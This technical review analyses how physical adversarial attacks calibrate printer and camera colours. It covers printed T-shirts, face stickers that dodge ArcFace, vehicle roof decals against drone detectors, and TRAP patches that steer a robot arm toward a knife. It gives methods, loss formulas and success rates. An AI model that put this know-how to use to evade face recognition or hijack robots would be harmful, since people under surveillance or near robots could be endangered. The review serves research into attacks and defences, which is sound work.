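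To model the folds, the researchers filmed people in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked its corners from frame to frame. They then bent the digital pattern in the same way using a thin plate spline, a smooth warp that moves a set of marked points to their new positions. In print, this warp accounts for 20 of the 39 percentage points between the full method and the Thys patch, and for 21 of 33 against the detector Faster R-CNN.

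The warp's benefit varied more than these averages suggest. In further tests with five new people, it raised success from 27 to 53 per cent for crouching wearers, but only from 69 to 73 per cent in an office and from 51 to 54 per cent at a crossroads.

That leaves 19 points between the Thys patch and the pattern made without the warp. The colour map does not necessarily explain this gap, even though only the newer pattern used one, because the two patterns were already 24 points apart in the digital test, before they were printed. They also differ in their attack loss, random transformations and training. If the digital test applied the colour map, the map could have contributed to those 24 points, but only by making the test resemble the conditions for which the newer pattern was designed.

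There is also little sign that the colour map reduced how much success was lost in printing. The full method and the version without the warp, which both used the map, each kept 77 per cent of their digital success on the printed shirt, while the Thys patch kept 75 per cent. If the map had greatly improved the printed colours, the gap should have been larger. This is weak evidence, because the digital and printed tests used different videos and the printed ones included unfamiliar people and places.

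The outdoor result is also hard to attribute to colour. The full method dropped from 64 per cent indoors to 47 per cent outdoors. A map that suited only indoor light could explain that drop, but the pattern without the warp used the same map and lost only 3 points. Something else about the outdoor videos, perhaps the distance or the way people moved, probably contributed.

### No test of the colour map alone

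Neither version of the paper tests the full method with only the colour map removed, so the closest comparison is between the two versions. The attack's success rates were 79 per cent digitally and 63 per cent in print in the 2019 version, which didn't use the map, and 74 and 57 per cent in the later version, which did. The drop from digital to print was 16 points without the map and 17 with it. But the researchers had also changed the phone and other settings and made the filming more varied, and this harder test could have hidden a real improvement from the map.

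They did vary the weight of the smoothness term with the map in place, as the supplement to *Adversarial T-shirt* records.

| Smoothness weight | Digital | Printed | Lost in printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 51% | 31 points |
| 3 | 74% | 57% | 17 points |
| 5 | 69% | 55% | 14 points |

The lowest weight, which allowed the finest detail, produced the strongest attack as a digital file but the weakest as a printed shirt. The researchers suggest that the camera could not capture the sharp pattern well. The constraint lowered the attack's success by 8 points on the file but raised it by 6 in print, a trade-off that nobody has demonstrated for NPS. The colour map also left much uncorrected, since the loss in printing almost doubled when the weight fell from 3 to 1, although the map was available for both.

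Hu and colleagues' later camouflage shirt and trousers hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 85.94 per cent of cases, compared with 19.27 per cent for clothes designed without the simulated deformations and none for a random camouflage pattern. This is a well-controlled test of deformation, but it didn't vary the colour calibration, so it doesn't settle the matter. The camouflage also used only a few fixed colours, so a designer could print and photograph each one and use the measured values directly instead of predicting them with a polynomial.

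## Face stickers and robot patches with neural colour maps

A neural network can replace the T-shirt study's polynomial. The simplest version still predicts each photographed colour from a single digital colour. A larger network can take a whole image and predict its photograph, including blur and other effects that a map of single colours cannot represent.

Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, used the larger kind. Like Kurakin and colleagues, they altered whole photographs, printed them, photographed the prints and ran the results through Inception v3. Their target was harder: an attack counted only if the classifier gave the label it had ranked least likely for the clean image. They also allowed more noise, up to 30 levels per colour value instead of 16.

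### Two hundred photographs and their prints

To train the network, Jan and colleagues printed 200 ordinary photographs on a Canon inkjet and photographed the prints with an iPhone 6s. They tried two existing designs for turning one kind of image into another. Both designs train a generator p, which turns a digital image x into a simulated photograph p(x), against a discriminator C, which estimates the probability that a photograph is real. The two designs share this part of the loss:

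$$\mathbb{E}\log C(x_{photo})+\mathbb{E}\log\big(1-C(p(x))\big)$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives a simulated photograph a 10 per cent chance of being real, the second term is log 0.9, or about −0.1. If the generator improves and that chance rises to 90 per cent, the term falls to log 0.1, or about −2.3.

On its own, this loss rewards any convincing photograph, even one with the wrong colours. The first design, pix2pix, therefore adds the pixel-by-pixel difference between the simulated photograph and the real one. The pairs must line up closely, because if the real photographs are a pixel or two out of place, the network learns a blur that the camera didn't cause. The second design, CycleGAN, trains another generator to turn simulated photographs back into digital images, and penalises any difference from the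 originals. It doesn't need matched pairs, so misalignment does less harm.

To decide how many training pairs they needed, the researchers compared simulated photographs with real ones by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. With pix2pix, SSIM rose from 0.37 for 50 pairs to 0.45 for 200, but only to 0.46 for 300, so they used 200.

These values are surprisingly low. In a separate test on 30 images, the researchers found an SSIM of 0.69 between a digital image and the photograph of its print. If they prepared the images the same way for both tests, the unaltered file resembled the photograph more than the network's prediction did. The network may have added plausible texture in the wrong places, which lowers SSIM sharply. A baseline on the same images would have shown whether the prediction was an improvement.

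### What neighbouring pixels add

Suppose that a camera's blur makes each photographed value half the pixel's own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's in the same row. A blue line one pixel wide, with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 across it, is recorded as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. In the middle of a wide blue area, the value stays at 1. A per-pixel map must give the same answer for a digital value of 1 in both places. If the two cases are equally common, its best answer is 0.75, which is wrong by 0.25 in both. A network that also receives the neighbouring pixels can get both right. It can also use those pixels to learn how ink spreads at the edge of a shape.

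However, an image-to-image network can overfit more easily, because it has millions of weights, compared with the 30 coefficients of the T-shirt polynomial. Two hundred photographs contain millions of pixels, but if they all come from one printer, one phone and one room, the network can learn peculiarities of that session that don't hold elsewhere. Bagley and colleagues point out that neighbouring colours mix by different amounts as the distance to the camera changes, and photographs taken from a single distance give the network examples of only one amount.

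Training the network on ordinary photographs is also risky, because they seldom contain anything like a strong adversarial pattern. The network's predictions for such patterns are therefore largely extrapolation, and an optimiser can exploit the errors, as it can with the T-shirt map.

According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), an accurate differentiable model of printer and camera is usually infeasible because modern cameras process images in so many steps. In anti-counterfeiting, however, *TURBO* (2023) trained an image-to-image network to predict how finely detailed templates would look once printed, and presents an example that is almost indistinguishable from the real print. That work used an industrial printer and one type of template, so an attacker with an office printer and an unknown camera would face a much harder task.

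Jan and colleagues used 200 image pairs for training, and most of the project's roughly 3,000 photographs must have been used to test the attacks. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless describes the number of pairs they collected as enormous. It reports that a later method, MetaAttack (2021), aimed to reduce the burden of collecting them. MetaAttack trains a generator of adversarial images on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples.

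### Noise added after the map

The T-shirt designers passed their pattern through the colour map at every step. Jan and colleagues instead ran the clean photograph X through the network once and added the noise to the result. They then optimised the noise with EOT, over random rotations, shifts and changes of size:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_t\,J\big(f(t(p(X)+\delta))\big)$$

They printed p(X) + δ, a simulated photograph with noise added. The network never processed the noise, so it couldn't predict how printing would change it. This avoids the risk of exploiting the network's errors, but it also means that the network's learned model of blur isn't applied to the fine perturbation, where it would be most useful.

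The researchers had a different reason for this design. They printed and photographed 30 images in four successive rounds, and SSIM with the original fell to 0.69, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42. Most of the damage seemed to happen in the first round, so they reasoned that an image that had already lost its fragile detail would change less when printed again. Their figures support this only indirectly, because they compared each round with the original instead of with the previous round.

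They tested the attacks on 102 new images. The table gives the share of printed images that the classifier assigned to the chosen class.

| Method | Image that received the noise | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Clean file | 0% |
| RP2, optimised on photographs of the clean print | Clean file | 55% |
| EOT | Clean file | 78% |
| EOT | Real photograph of the print | 84% |
| EOT | Simulated photograph, CycleGAN | 85% |
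| EOT | Simulated photograph, pix2pix | 91% |

The pix2pix version beat ordinary EOT by 13 points, or about 13 images, but the results don't suggest that a more faithful simulation made a stronger attack. If accuracy were the reason for the gain, real photographs should have worked at least as well as simulated ones, and they did slightly worse. CycleGAN's output was closer than pix2pix's to the real photographs on a perceptual measure (0.28 against 0.38, where lower is closer), but it produced the weaker attack. These differences of six or seven images could be chance.

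Jan and colleagues suggest that the simulated photographs had lost some features of the original class, which made them easier to attack. The noise limit supports this explanation, because it restricted δ to 30 levels but did not count the changes the network had already made to the image. In the repeated-printing test, one round of printing and photography changed pixel values by about 42 levels (root mean square). If the simulation was similar, the pix2pix attack altered the original far more than ordinary EOT did. A fair control would have dulled and blurred each photograph with a simple filter before running EOT on it.

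Tests with other devices also fit this explanation. Switching to a Xerox laser printer raised ordinary EOT from 78 to 91 per cent, the same gain the network had given it. The pix2pix version rose from 91 to 97 per cent, although its network had been trained on the Canon. The researchers credit the Xerox's higher resolution. When a Motorola phone replaced the iPhone, the pix2pix version still reached 90 per cent, while EOT fell to 68. If an attack depended on matching one particular printer and phone, both changes should have weakened it.

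As Wang and colleagues point out, altering a whole photograph is also impractical outside the laboratory, because an attacker can rarely reprint everything in front of a camera. A sticker or patch has no clean photograph underneath to convert in advance, so its designer has to pass the pattern itself through the colour map.

### A 512-colour palette for forehead stickers

Zheng, Fan and colleagues did this with a much smaller network in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021). Their method, PadvFace, designs a sticker 13 cm wide and 5.8 cm high for the wearer's forehead. They attacked ArcFace, a model that turns each face into a list of numbers. A recognition system compares two faces by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. In a dodging attack, the sticker has to lower the similarity between two images of the same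 person.

The image that reaches the model is, in outline,

$$x'=t_{face}\big((1-M)\,x+M\,t_{sticker}(m(\delta))\big)+v.$$

Here m is the colour map, t_sticker bends and shifts the sticker, M marks its place on the face x, t_face changes the pose and lighting, and v is random noise. As in the T-shirt study, the map acts on δ inside the loss.

To fit m, Zheng and colleagues made a digital palette of 512 colours, the number that eight levels per channel would give. They arranged the colours in 16 rows of 32 squares, each 40 by 40 pixels. They printed the sheet, photographed it from 50 cm under the normal light of their test room, and averaged the pixels of each square in the photo. The paper names the printer only as "Canon Generic Plus PCL6", a driver for many Canon machines, so anyone repeating the work would struggle to find the same printer.

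The map is a multilayer perceptron, a network of simple weighted sums with a non-linear function between them:

$$m(c)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1c+b_1)+b_2$$

The network takes the three channels of a colour c, computes 100 intermediate values and combines them into the three channels of the photographed colour. Its 703 parameters were fitted to 512 × 3 = 1,536 measured values. After 100,000 passes through the palette, the mean squared error was 0.0001 on a scale where each channel runs from 0 to 1. The typical error, taken as the square root, was 0.01, or about 2.6 levels out of 255.

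### Why the sticker fits worse than the chart

The researchers then printed and photographed adversarial stickers and compared the photographs with the digital stickers, before and after applying the map.

| Compared with the photographed sticker | PSNR | Structural similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital sticker | 18.27 dB | 0.55 | 0.014 |
| Sticker after the colour map | 21.58 dB | 0.62 | 0.006 |

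Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) restates the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale:

$$PSNR=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{MSE}$$

A higher value means a closer match, although the paper's table mistakenly marks lower as better. The rise of 3.31 decibels means that the map removed about 53 per cent of the squared error, reducing the typical error from about 31 colour levels to about 21. The remaining squared error is still at least 60 times that on the palette.

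The palette error makes the colour map look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. Zheng and colleagues measured the error on the same colours they used for training, with only about two measurements per adjustable parameter. They also averaged each square before fitting, which removes most of the camera noise and printed texture that remain in a photograph of a sticker.

A map that is exact for every colour on the chart can still do no better than this on a sticker. For example, a printer and camera might turn black into 0.1 and white into 0.8, and a sticker might have black and white stripes one pixel wide. If the camera blurs the stripes together, it records 0.45 everywhere. The map predicts 0.1 and 0.8, so each pixel is off by 0.35 and the mean squared error is 0.1225. Without the map, the digital values of 0 and 1 are off by 0.45 and 0.55, for a mean squared error of 0.2525. The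 map roughly halves the error, much as the real one did, and the remaining error comes entirely from blur.

Structural similarity hints that something similar happened on the real stickers. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, its value for a small window is a product of three factors:

$$SSIM=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}\cdot r$$

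The first factor compares the average brightness μ of the two windows, the second compares their contrast σ, and r is the correlation between their patterns. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. A smooth colour map can correct brightness and overall contrast, but it barely changes r. The modest rise from 0.55 to 0.62 therefore suggests that much of the mismatch was in the pattern. Blur, noise or a slightly misaligned photograph would reduce r.

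Some of this leftover error probably doesn't affect the attack. ArcFace normally takes images of 112 × 112 pixels, while the sticker file is 900 pixels wide. Even if the sticker filled the width of the model's input, each input pixel would cover about 64 pixels of the file. Shrinking the image that much largely cancels errors that vary from pixel to pixel, but leaves a steady colour shift. The map may therefore have removed a larger share of the error that affects ArcFace than the 53 per cent it removed overall. Shrinking both images to ArcFace's input size before comparing them would have tested this.

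### Three stickers with the map and three without

Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of the colour map, which the T-shirt study did not. They designed dodging stickers for three people with and without the map, keeping the rest of the method the same, and photographed the wearers with a neutral expression in normal light.

| Person | Sticker designed with map | Sticker designed without map | No sticker |
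|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 02 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

The entries are cosine similarities to a reference photograph of the same person, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The map helped in all three cases, but the stickers designed without it had already achieved 92 per cent of the total drop, so the uncalibrated prints here were only slightly weaker.

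The paper gives no success rates, because these depend on the similarity that a system requires for a match. At a threshold of 0.30, for example, these averages suggest that persons 01 and 10 would escape recognition with either sticker, while person 02 would be recognised with both. At 0.35, person 02 would escape only with the colour-mapped sticker. Whether an improvement of 0.03 to 0.07 changes the result therefore depends on the threshold the operator sets.

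Three people are also too few to establish the size of the effect. Even if the map did nothing, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all three results favouring it. Other results in the paper vary by much more than 0.07 under what seem to be the same conditions. One version of PadvFace brought persons 04, 07 and 09 down to 0.25, 0.31 and 0.28 in one experiment but only to 0.50, 0.44 and 0.50 in another, both with a neutral expression and normal light. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the researchers photographed both stickers for each person in the same session, as the single no-sticker value suggests, the comparison is more reliable than this variation would suggest.

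A larger comparison tested PadvFace against Advhat, an earlier sticker attack that had no colour map. Across ten people, the average similarity was 0.31 for PadvFace and 0.38 for Advhat, a statistically significant difference. But PadvFace also used a new optimiser that starts with easy views and gradually adds harder ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the colour map.

The map seems to work across some changes in brightness. Zheng and colleagues fitted it under a single brightness, then tested stickers under dimmer and brighter settings of the same lamp. For the version that did not simulate lighting changes, the average similarity over three people was 0.48 in normal light and 0.47 and 0.46 in the other two settings. The phone's automatic exposure may have compensated for the change. A lamp of a different colour would have been a harder test.

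### Colour calibration for a robot's camera

*TRAP* uses the same kind of map for printed patches that can make a robot arm reach for a knife when its user has asked for a carrot. Its network has two hidden layers of 16 values each and 387 parameters in total. The researchers printed a board of reference colours, photographed it at the scene and trained the network on the pairs of reference and photographed colours. When designing the patch, they applied the map first and then a perspective transform that placed the patch on the table in the camera's view.

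Between its layers, the network uses a function called LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The result is a map made of straight pieces, and this suits a printer's limits better than a quadratic does. Take the imaginary printer from the T-shirt example, for which the photographed blue rises to 0.5 at a digital blue of 0.6 and then stays there. The formula

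$$B'=\tfrac{5}{6}\big(B-\max(0,\,B-0.6)\big)$$

describes it exactly, and a few LeakyReLU units can reproduce this formula. On the flat part, where the attack loss has no gradient, only the other terms in the loss can move an unprintable blue. *TRAP* has two that act directly on the patch, one for smoothness and one that keeps the patch similar to a chosen picture.

The smoothness term may also have protected the map from its main weakness. The researchers gave the term a weight of 100 in the physical tests. In a separate comparison, raising the weight from 0.5 to 100 cut the share of fine detail in the patch by 98.7 per cent. A patch with broad, soft areas of colour resembles the squares on a colour board much more than a finely patterned sticker does, so a per-pixel map should predict well how it will look in a photograph.

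The paper reports neither the number of colours on the board nor the map's error. As evidence for the calibration, it shows a photograph of a real scene beside two simulated versions, one made with the map and one without. The calibrated version looks closer to the photograph. The paper gives no success rate to support its claim that uncalibrated patches generally fail in print.

All the reported robot trials used calibrated patches. With a 20 cm patch uncovered on the table, the attack altered the robot's intermediate reasoning at least once in 13 of 15 trials, and the robot completed the attacker's task in five. With a patch the size of a small tablecloth and objects standing on it, the robot completed the attacker's task in 19 of 50 trials for one optimisation method and 17 of 50 for another. These success rates of 33 to 38 per cent are well below the 76 per cent that the same robot model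 reached in simulation, although the tasks differed. The researchers blame the failures on large arm movements that changed the view and on the model's tendency to mistake the patch for the target object. Better colour calibration would not obviously fix either problem.

Repeating the trials with an uncalibrated print would have measured what the colour map contributed, though 50 trials might have been too few. If the calibrated patch succeeds 38 per cent of the time, 50 trials with each patch could reliably detect only a very large drop, such as one to about 13 per cent. Detecting a drop of five percentage points just as reliably would take roughly 1,400 trials with each patch.

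## Vehicle roof decals limited to a measured ink set

A colour map can mispredict some colours, and an optimiser tends to find them. A hard palette avoids this risk by allowing only measured colours. Shrestha and colleagues used such a palette to design vehicle roof decals meant to make a drone's vision software miss the vehicle. They also designed decals with an unmeasured palette, keeping all seventeen other recorded settings the same, so their comparison is the closest available test of how much a measured palette weakens the attack.

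Nearly all of the testing took place in simulation, using a rendered city seen from about 20 to 60 metres up. The researchers optimised each 2-metre-wide square decal on 855 near-overhead views of seven vehicles, then tested it on 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups. The test views ranged from straight down to 70 degrees off vertical.

The decals were optimised to fool two kinds of model. SegFormer-B0 is a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as vehicle, road and so on, and RetinaNet is a detector, which draws a box around each vehicle. The researchers then tested the finished decals on nine other models.

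### From 216 colours to eight inks

The unmeasured palette came from a colour cube, a set of evenly spaced RGB values. To test how accurately their printer reproduced such a cube, the researchers printed one with 216 colours, scanned the sheet and used markers in its corners to straighten the scan. Half the scanned colours differed from the requested ones by more than 14.4 ΔE00 units, and one in twenty differed by more than 24.9. Mean chroma fell from 60.1 to 32.7, a drop of about 46 per cent.

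These errors look worse than they would for an ordinary picture because a colour cube contains so many extreme colours. Six levels per channel give 216 colours. If the levels run from 0 to 255, 152 of these colours have at least one channel at its minimum or maximum, and many of those lie outside any printer's gamut.

The software then reduced the 216 scanned colours to eight representative printed colours, which the researchers call inks. Because a scanner measured these colours, they account for the printer but not for the camera under attack. Every decal also had to resemble an ordinary cargo marking, and the program added that marking's colours to the palette. The researchers report that the median distance from the decal's colours to the nearest reproducible colour fell from 8.0 units with the cube palette to 0.0 with the measured one. They conclude that the printer can produce every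 colour in the measured decal, but a median of zero guarantees this for only half of the colours. The colours added from the cargo marking would be worth checking.

### Pulling colours towards an ink and snapping them to it

During optimisation, two penalties keep colours close to the inks. Let d_k be the ΔE00 distance from a pixel to ink k. The ink penalty, averaged over the pixels, is

$$L_{ink}=-\frac{\beta}{\Delta_{ref}}\log\sum_k e^{-d_k/\beta},$$

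where β is 0.25 and Δ_ref is a fixed distance that sets the scale. This is a soft minimum. It stays close to the distance to the nearest ink, but it changes smoothly where the nearest-colour version of the non-printability score (NPS) has a kink.

Suppose a pixel is 3.0 units from one ink, 3.2 from another and far from the rest. The soft minimum is then 2.91 before the division by Δ_ref, and the two inks supply 69 and 31 per cent of the pull. If the distances were 3 and 5, the farther ink would supply only 0.03 per cent. The smoothing therefore matters only for pixels almost equally far from two inks. Since eight inks are likely to be many units apart, most pixels will be pulled towards a single ink, as with the nearest-colour score.

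The gamut penalty is zero within the tolerance Δ_ref and rises beyond it:

$$L_{gamut}=\frac{\max(0,\;\min_k d_k-\Delta_{ref})}{\Delta_{ref}}$$

With a tolerance of 5, for example, a pixel 4 units from its nearest ink would have a penalty of 0, and one 15 units away would have a penalty of 2. Despite its name, the penalty measures distance from the listed inks, not from the gamut, so like the NPS it can penalise printable colours that aren't on the list.

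The program enforces the palette with a projection, replacing the colour of each small region of a decal with the nearest ink before pasting the decal into a view. The model never receives an unlisted colour, so the optimiser cannot gain from using one, whereas under a penalty it could.

However, snapping a colour to the nearest ink removes the gradient. Suppose two inks have blue values of 0.2 and 0.6, and the program has stored 0.35 for a region. The region appears as 0.2, and raising the stored value to 0.36 changes nothing. The program therefore calculates the gradient as if the colour hadn't been snapped. If that gradient indicates that a little more blue would help, the stored value rises gradually until it passes 0.4, and the region jumps to 0.6. The gradient was measured at 0.2, so it didn't show whether 0.6 would be better.

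When the researchers fitted a decal to just four views, the loss stuck at 0.68 within 100 steps. It fell to 0.43 when they stored a score for every ink in every region, which let the gradient compare the inks. On the three test vehicles, the same change made almost no difference, with success rates of 0.139 and 0.136. It may have helped against another segmentation model, UPerNet-Swin-T, where the original method had a success rate of 0.005 and a version with both the ink scores and a revised attack loss reached 0.059. A weak optimiser can therefore make a limited palette seem to weaken an attack more than it does.

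Hu and colleagues also restricted their camouflage clothing to a fixed palette, but mainly optimised the shapes. Each colour has a set of control points, and the closer a pixel is to one of these points, the more likely it is to take that colour. During training, each pixel is a mixture dominated by its most likely colour. For example, if three colours have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the most likely colour makes up 91 per cent of the mixture, ignoring the random numbers the method adds. In the finished pattern, each pixel has a single palette colour.

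The limited palette seems to have barely weakened this attack. Hu and colleagues tried several colour combinations, and on screen every pattern hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in more than 97 per cent of cases. The printed clothes worked almost equally well indoors (86.46 per cent) and outdoors (85.42 per cent). The clothes cover most of a person seen from 3 metres away, though, while the decal covers part of a vehicle seen from at least 20 metres.

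### Subtracting the effect of an ordinary decal

Any object on a roof hides part of the vehicle, so even an unoptimised one may cause a model to fail. Shrestha and colleagues therefore calculated net attack success by subtracting a control's failure rate from the decal's.

The control is the unoptimised cargo marking, printed in the simulation at the same size and in the same place. Both attack success rates (ASR) count only views in which the model located the vehicle with no decal on it. For segmentation, the model counts as locating the vehicle if the labelled area and the true area have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

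The control matters most for CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes its class as a text prompt. With the prompt "a car", the measured-palette decal made CLIPSeg fail in 43.3 per cent of views in one run. The control, a plain cargo marking, made it fail in 32.6 per cent, so the decal's net success was only about 11 percentage points.

The decal's net success also depends on the choice of control. In the SegFormer-B0 run, the measured-palette decal had a success rate of 12.7 per cent. The cargo marking caused failures in 0.1 per cent of views and a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2 per cent, so the decal's net success is 12.6 percentage points against the marking but only 4.5 against the square. The marking seems to help the model. On the box truck, whose blank roof the model often half missed, adding the marking raised the IoU by 0.153 on average, compared with 0.085 for the grey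 square. The choice of control doesn't affect comparisons between palettes, because the researchers subtracted the same control from each.

### The measured palette against the colour cube

For each palette, Shrestha and colleagues optimised three decals, changing only the random seed. The table gives average success rates without subtracting the control rate, which is in the second column. The differences are calculated from unrounded values.

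| Model | Control | Cube palette | Measured palette | Difference | Do the three-run ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | No |
| FCN-R50 (segmentation) | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation, attacked directly) | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | No |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T (segmentation) | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | Yes |
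| UPerNet-Swin-T (segmentation) | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.326 | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.370 | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122 | No |
| RetinaNet (detector, attacked directly) | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002 | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007 | Barely separate |
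| FCOS (detector) | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010 | No |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018 | No |

The measured palette clearly did better on three of the six ordinary segmentation models and worse on CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. In a single run before the replication, it had done better on all six segmentation models, so testing only one decal per palette would have made the result look simpler than it was.

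Three runs per palette are still few. Six results can split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even complete separation has a p-value of 0.10. If the palettes made no difference, about one of the twelve rows would separate by chance, and eight did, counting the borderline case of Faster R-CNN. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the rows aren't independent. The same six decals produced all of them, so one unusually good decal can shift several rows at once.

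Restricting the attacker to printable colours strengthened the attack on some of the models. This was possible because the test compares two short lists of colours, neither of which contains all of the other's, and the printer's list happened to suit those models better.

The researchers also didn't test how the cube decal would perform in the duller colours that the printer would have given it, although such colour changes are the main reason for measuring a printer. They could have estimated this without more printing by replacing each colour in the decal with the scanned colour of the nearest square on the chart. The measured palette might then have outperformed the cube decal on more models, since its colours would have changed less.

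The largest difference, on DeepLabv3, should be interpreted cautiously. That model located the vehicle in only 678 of the 2,534 clean views, so its success rates describe about a quarter of the test. Many of its masks may also have been close to failing before the decal was added. Suppose a vehicle covers 100 pixels, and a model correctly marks 80 of them but also marks 45 pixels of road. The IoU is 80/145, or 0.55. A decal that removes 13 vehicle pixels from the mask lowers it to 0.46, which counts as a successful attack. For a better mask, with 95 correct pixels and 5 wrong ones, the same loss lowers the IoU only from 0.90 to 0.78.

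### Why the detectors barely reacted

No detector's net attack success exceeded 0.026 with either palette. The detectors' failure rates with the control, a plain cargo marking, were between a third and nine tenths of their raw failure rates with the optimised decal. With the measured palette, for example, FCOS failed in 5.3 per cent of views with the decal and in 4.9 per cent with the plain marking.

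The decals mainly affect the pixels they cover. On SegFormer-B0, the measured-palette decal removed 11.1 per cent of the visible vehicle pixels from the area beneath it and only 1.9 per cent from elsewhere. A hole of that size can spoil a mediocre mask, as in the DeepLabv3 example, but a detector can probably still recognise a vehicle from its bonnet, windows and sides. Most boxes remained, with slightly lower confidence. In the illustrated successes, the score typically fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to just below the 0.5 threshold.

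The attack was this weak even on RetinaNet, which the optimisation had targeted directly. Requiring one decal to work on every vehicle, at every height and position, seems to be a large part of the problem, at least for segmentation. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate decal for each of 24 overhead views of the two pickups. Even with the printing constraints, these decals fooled SegFormer-B0 in every view and removed 26.2 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the decal. The single decal designed for all vehicles succeeded in 41.7 per cent of the same views and removed 3.0 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the decal. The researchers didn't repeat the test with a detector.

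### Chroma, number of inks, or hue

The measured palette may have succeeded because duller colours suit a blurred aerial view, or because fewer colours make the search easier. The researchers tested these explanations on SegFormer-B0 with eleven more decals, one of which repeated the measured palette.

Three of the decals use the eight measured inks with their chroma scaled and their lightness and hue unchanged. Four others use 3, 5, 16 or 32 colours selected from the scanned chart. The last three keep the number of inks and their lightness and chroma but use random hues. Converting the altered colours back to RGB clipped some of them, so the chroma of the random palettes doesn't exactly match that of the measured inks.

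| Palette | Inks | Mean chroma | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, repeated | 8 | 32.8 | 0.151 |
| Half the chroma | 8 | 16.4 | 0.103 |
| 1.5 times the chroma | 8 | 47.7 | 0.146 |
| Twice the chroma | 8 | 58.6 | 0.142 |
| Chart colours | 3 | 31.9 | 0.110 |
| Chart colours | 5 | 31.7 | 0.119 |
| Chart colours | 16 | 34.0 | 0.107 |
| Chart colours | 32 | 33.7 | 0.126 |
| Random hues A | 8 | 30.2 | 0.035 |
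| Random hues B | 8 | 32.8 | 0.113 |
| Random hues C | 8 | 27.5 | 0.136 |

Low chroma doesn't explain the advantage. The palette with twice the chroma attacked about as well as the measured palette, even though it is more colourful than the cube palette, whose mean chroma is 54.6. The results also show no trend with the number of inks. The three random palettes differed little except in hue, but their results ranged from 0.035 to 0.136. The standard deviation of those results is 0.053, about three times the variation between seeds. The worst of the three decals was less effective than a plain grey square.

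Most of the eight measured inks' advantage over the cube palette seems to come from that particular selection of colours rather than from the printer's gamut. On this model, the eight inks had an average success rate of 0.147 over their three original runs, and the cube palette averaged 0.106. The palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 colours averaged only 0.116, although they came from the same chart as the eight inks and so describe the same printer. Shrestha and colleagues conclude more broadly that the particular colours a printer can reproduce matter more than how many there are or how saturated they are. The narrower reading is tentative too, because they optimised each of the other palettes only once.

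Hue may matter because the pattern and colours have to work together. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested this with clothing patterns made of polygons. The optimiser could move the polygons, but their colours had to come from a fixed palette of camouflage shades. On rendered people, a detector's average precision (AP) was 0.59 to 0.70 with a random pattern, depending on the palette. Optimising the layout lowered it to between 0.26 and 0.29. The five optimised palettes were almost equally effective, even though they ranged from desert to night colours.

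Repainting an optimised pattern with a different palette removed nearly all of its effect. Changing a single colour weakened it less, raising AP by about 0.17 when a very dark green became almost lime. This suggests that an uncalibrated printer could make a pattern fail by shifting every colour, which in effect repaints it after optimisation. However, the experiment involved no printing, and a real printer's shifts are usually smaller than the difference between two camouflage palettes, so the result doesn't show how large a shift a pattern can undergo and still work.

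### The cost of all the constraints together

The decals were limited in detail as well as palette. Each pixel of the drone's image covers 5.6 cm of ground, so a decal 2 metres wide spans about 36 pixels in the image, compared with 256 in its file. The program therefore blurred out detail that the camera couldn't record. It also penalised uneven colour within the shapes of the cargo marking and colours that strayed too far from the marking's own.

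Shrestha and colleagues measured the combined effect of the constraints by comparing a fully constrained decal with one made of free pixels, both 1.2 metres wide. The success rate on SegFormer-B0 was 0.042 for the free-pixel decal (roughly 76 of 1,800 views) and 0.001 for the constrained one (about two views). Both decals had the same training views, number of steps and other optimiser settings. The only recorded differences were the constraints, the cargo design that came with them, and the number of values the optimiser could adjust, which fell from 196,608 to 378. The comparison therefore isolates the combined effect of the constraints well, but it can't show how much of the drop was due to the palette.

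A comparison of decals 2 metres wide gives a smaller relative loss. A free-pixel decal succeeded in 26.5 per cent of all test views, against 12.7 per cent for the constrained one. The constraints may account for only part of this difference, because the free decal had two other advantages. The researchers trained it without simulated printing, so it didn't have to withstand random changes in ink, surface and light. They also seem to have optimised it against the segmentation model alone, while the constrained decal had to attack RetinaNet as well. However, a plain grey square already caused failures in 8.2 per cent of views. Subtracting that from both rates leaves 18.3 and 4.5 per cent, a loss of about three quarters instead of half.

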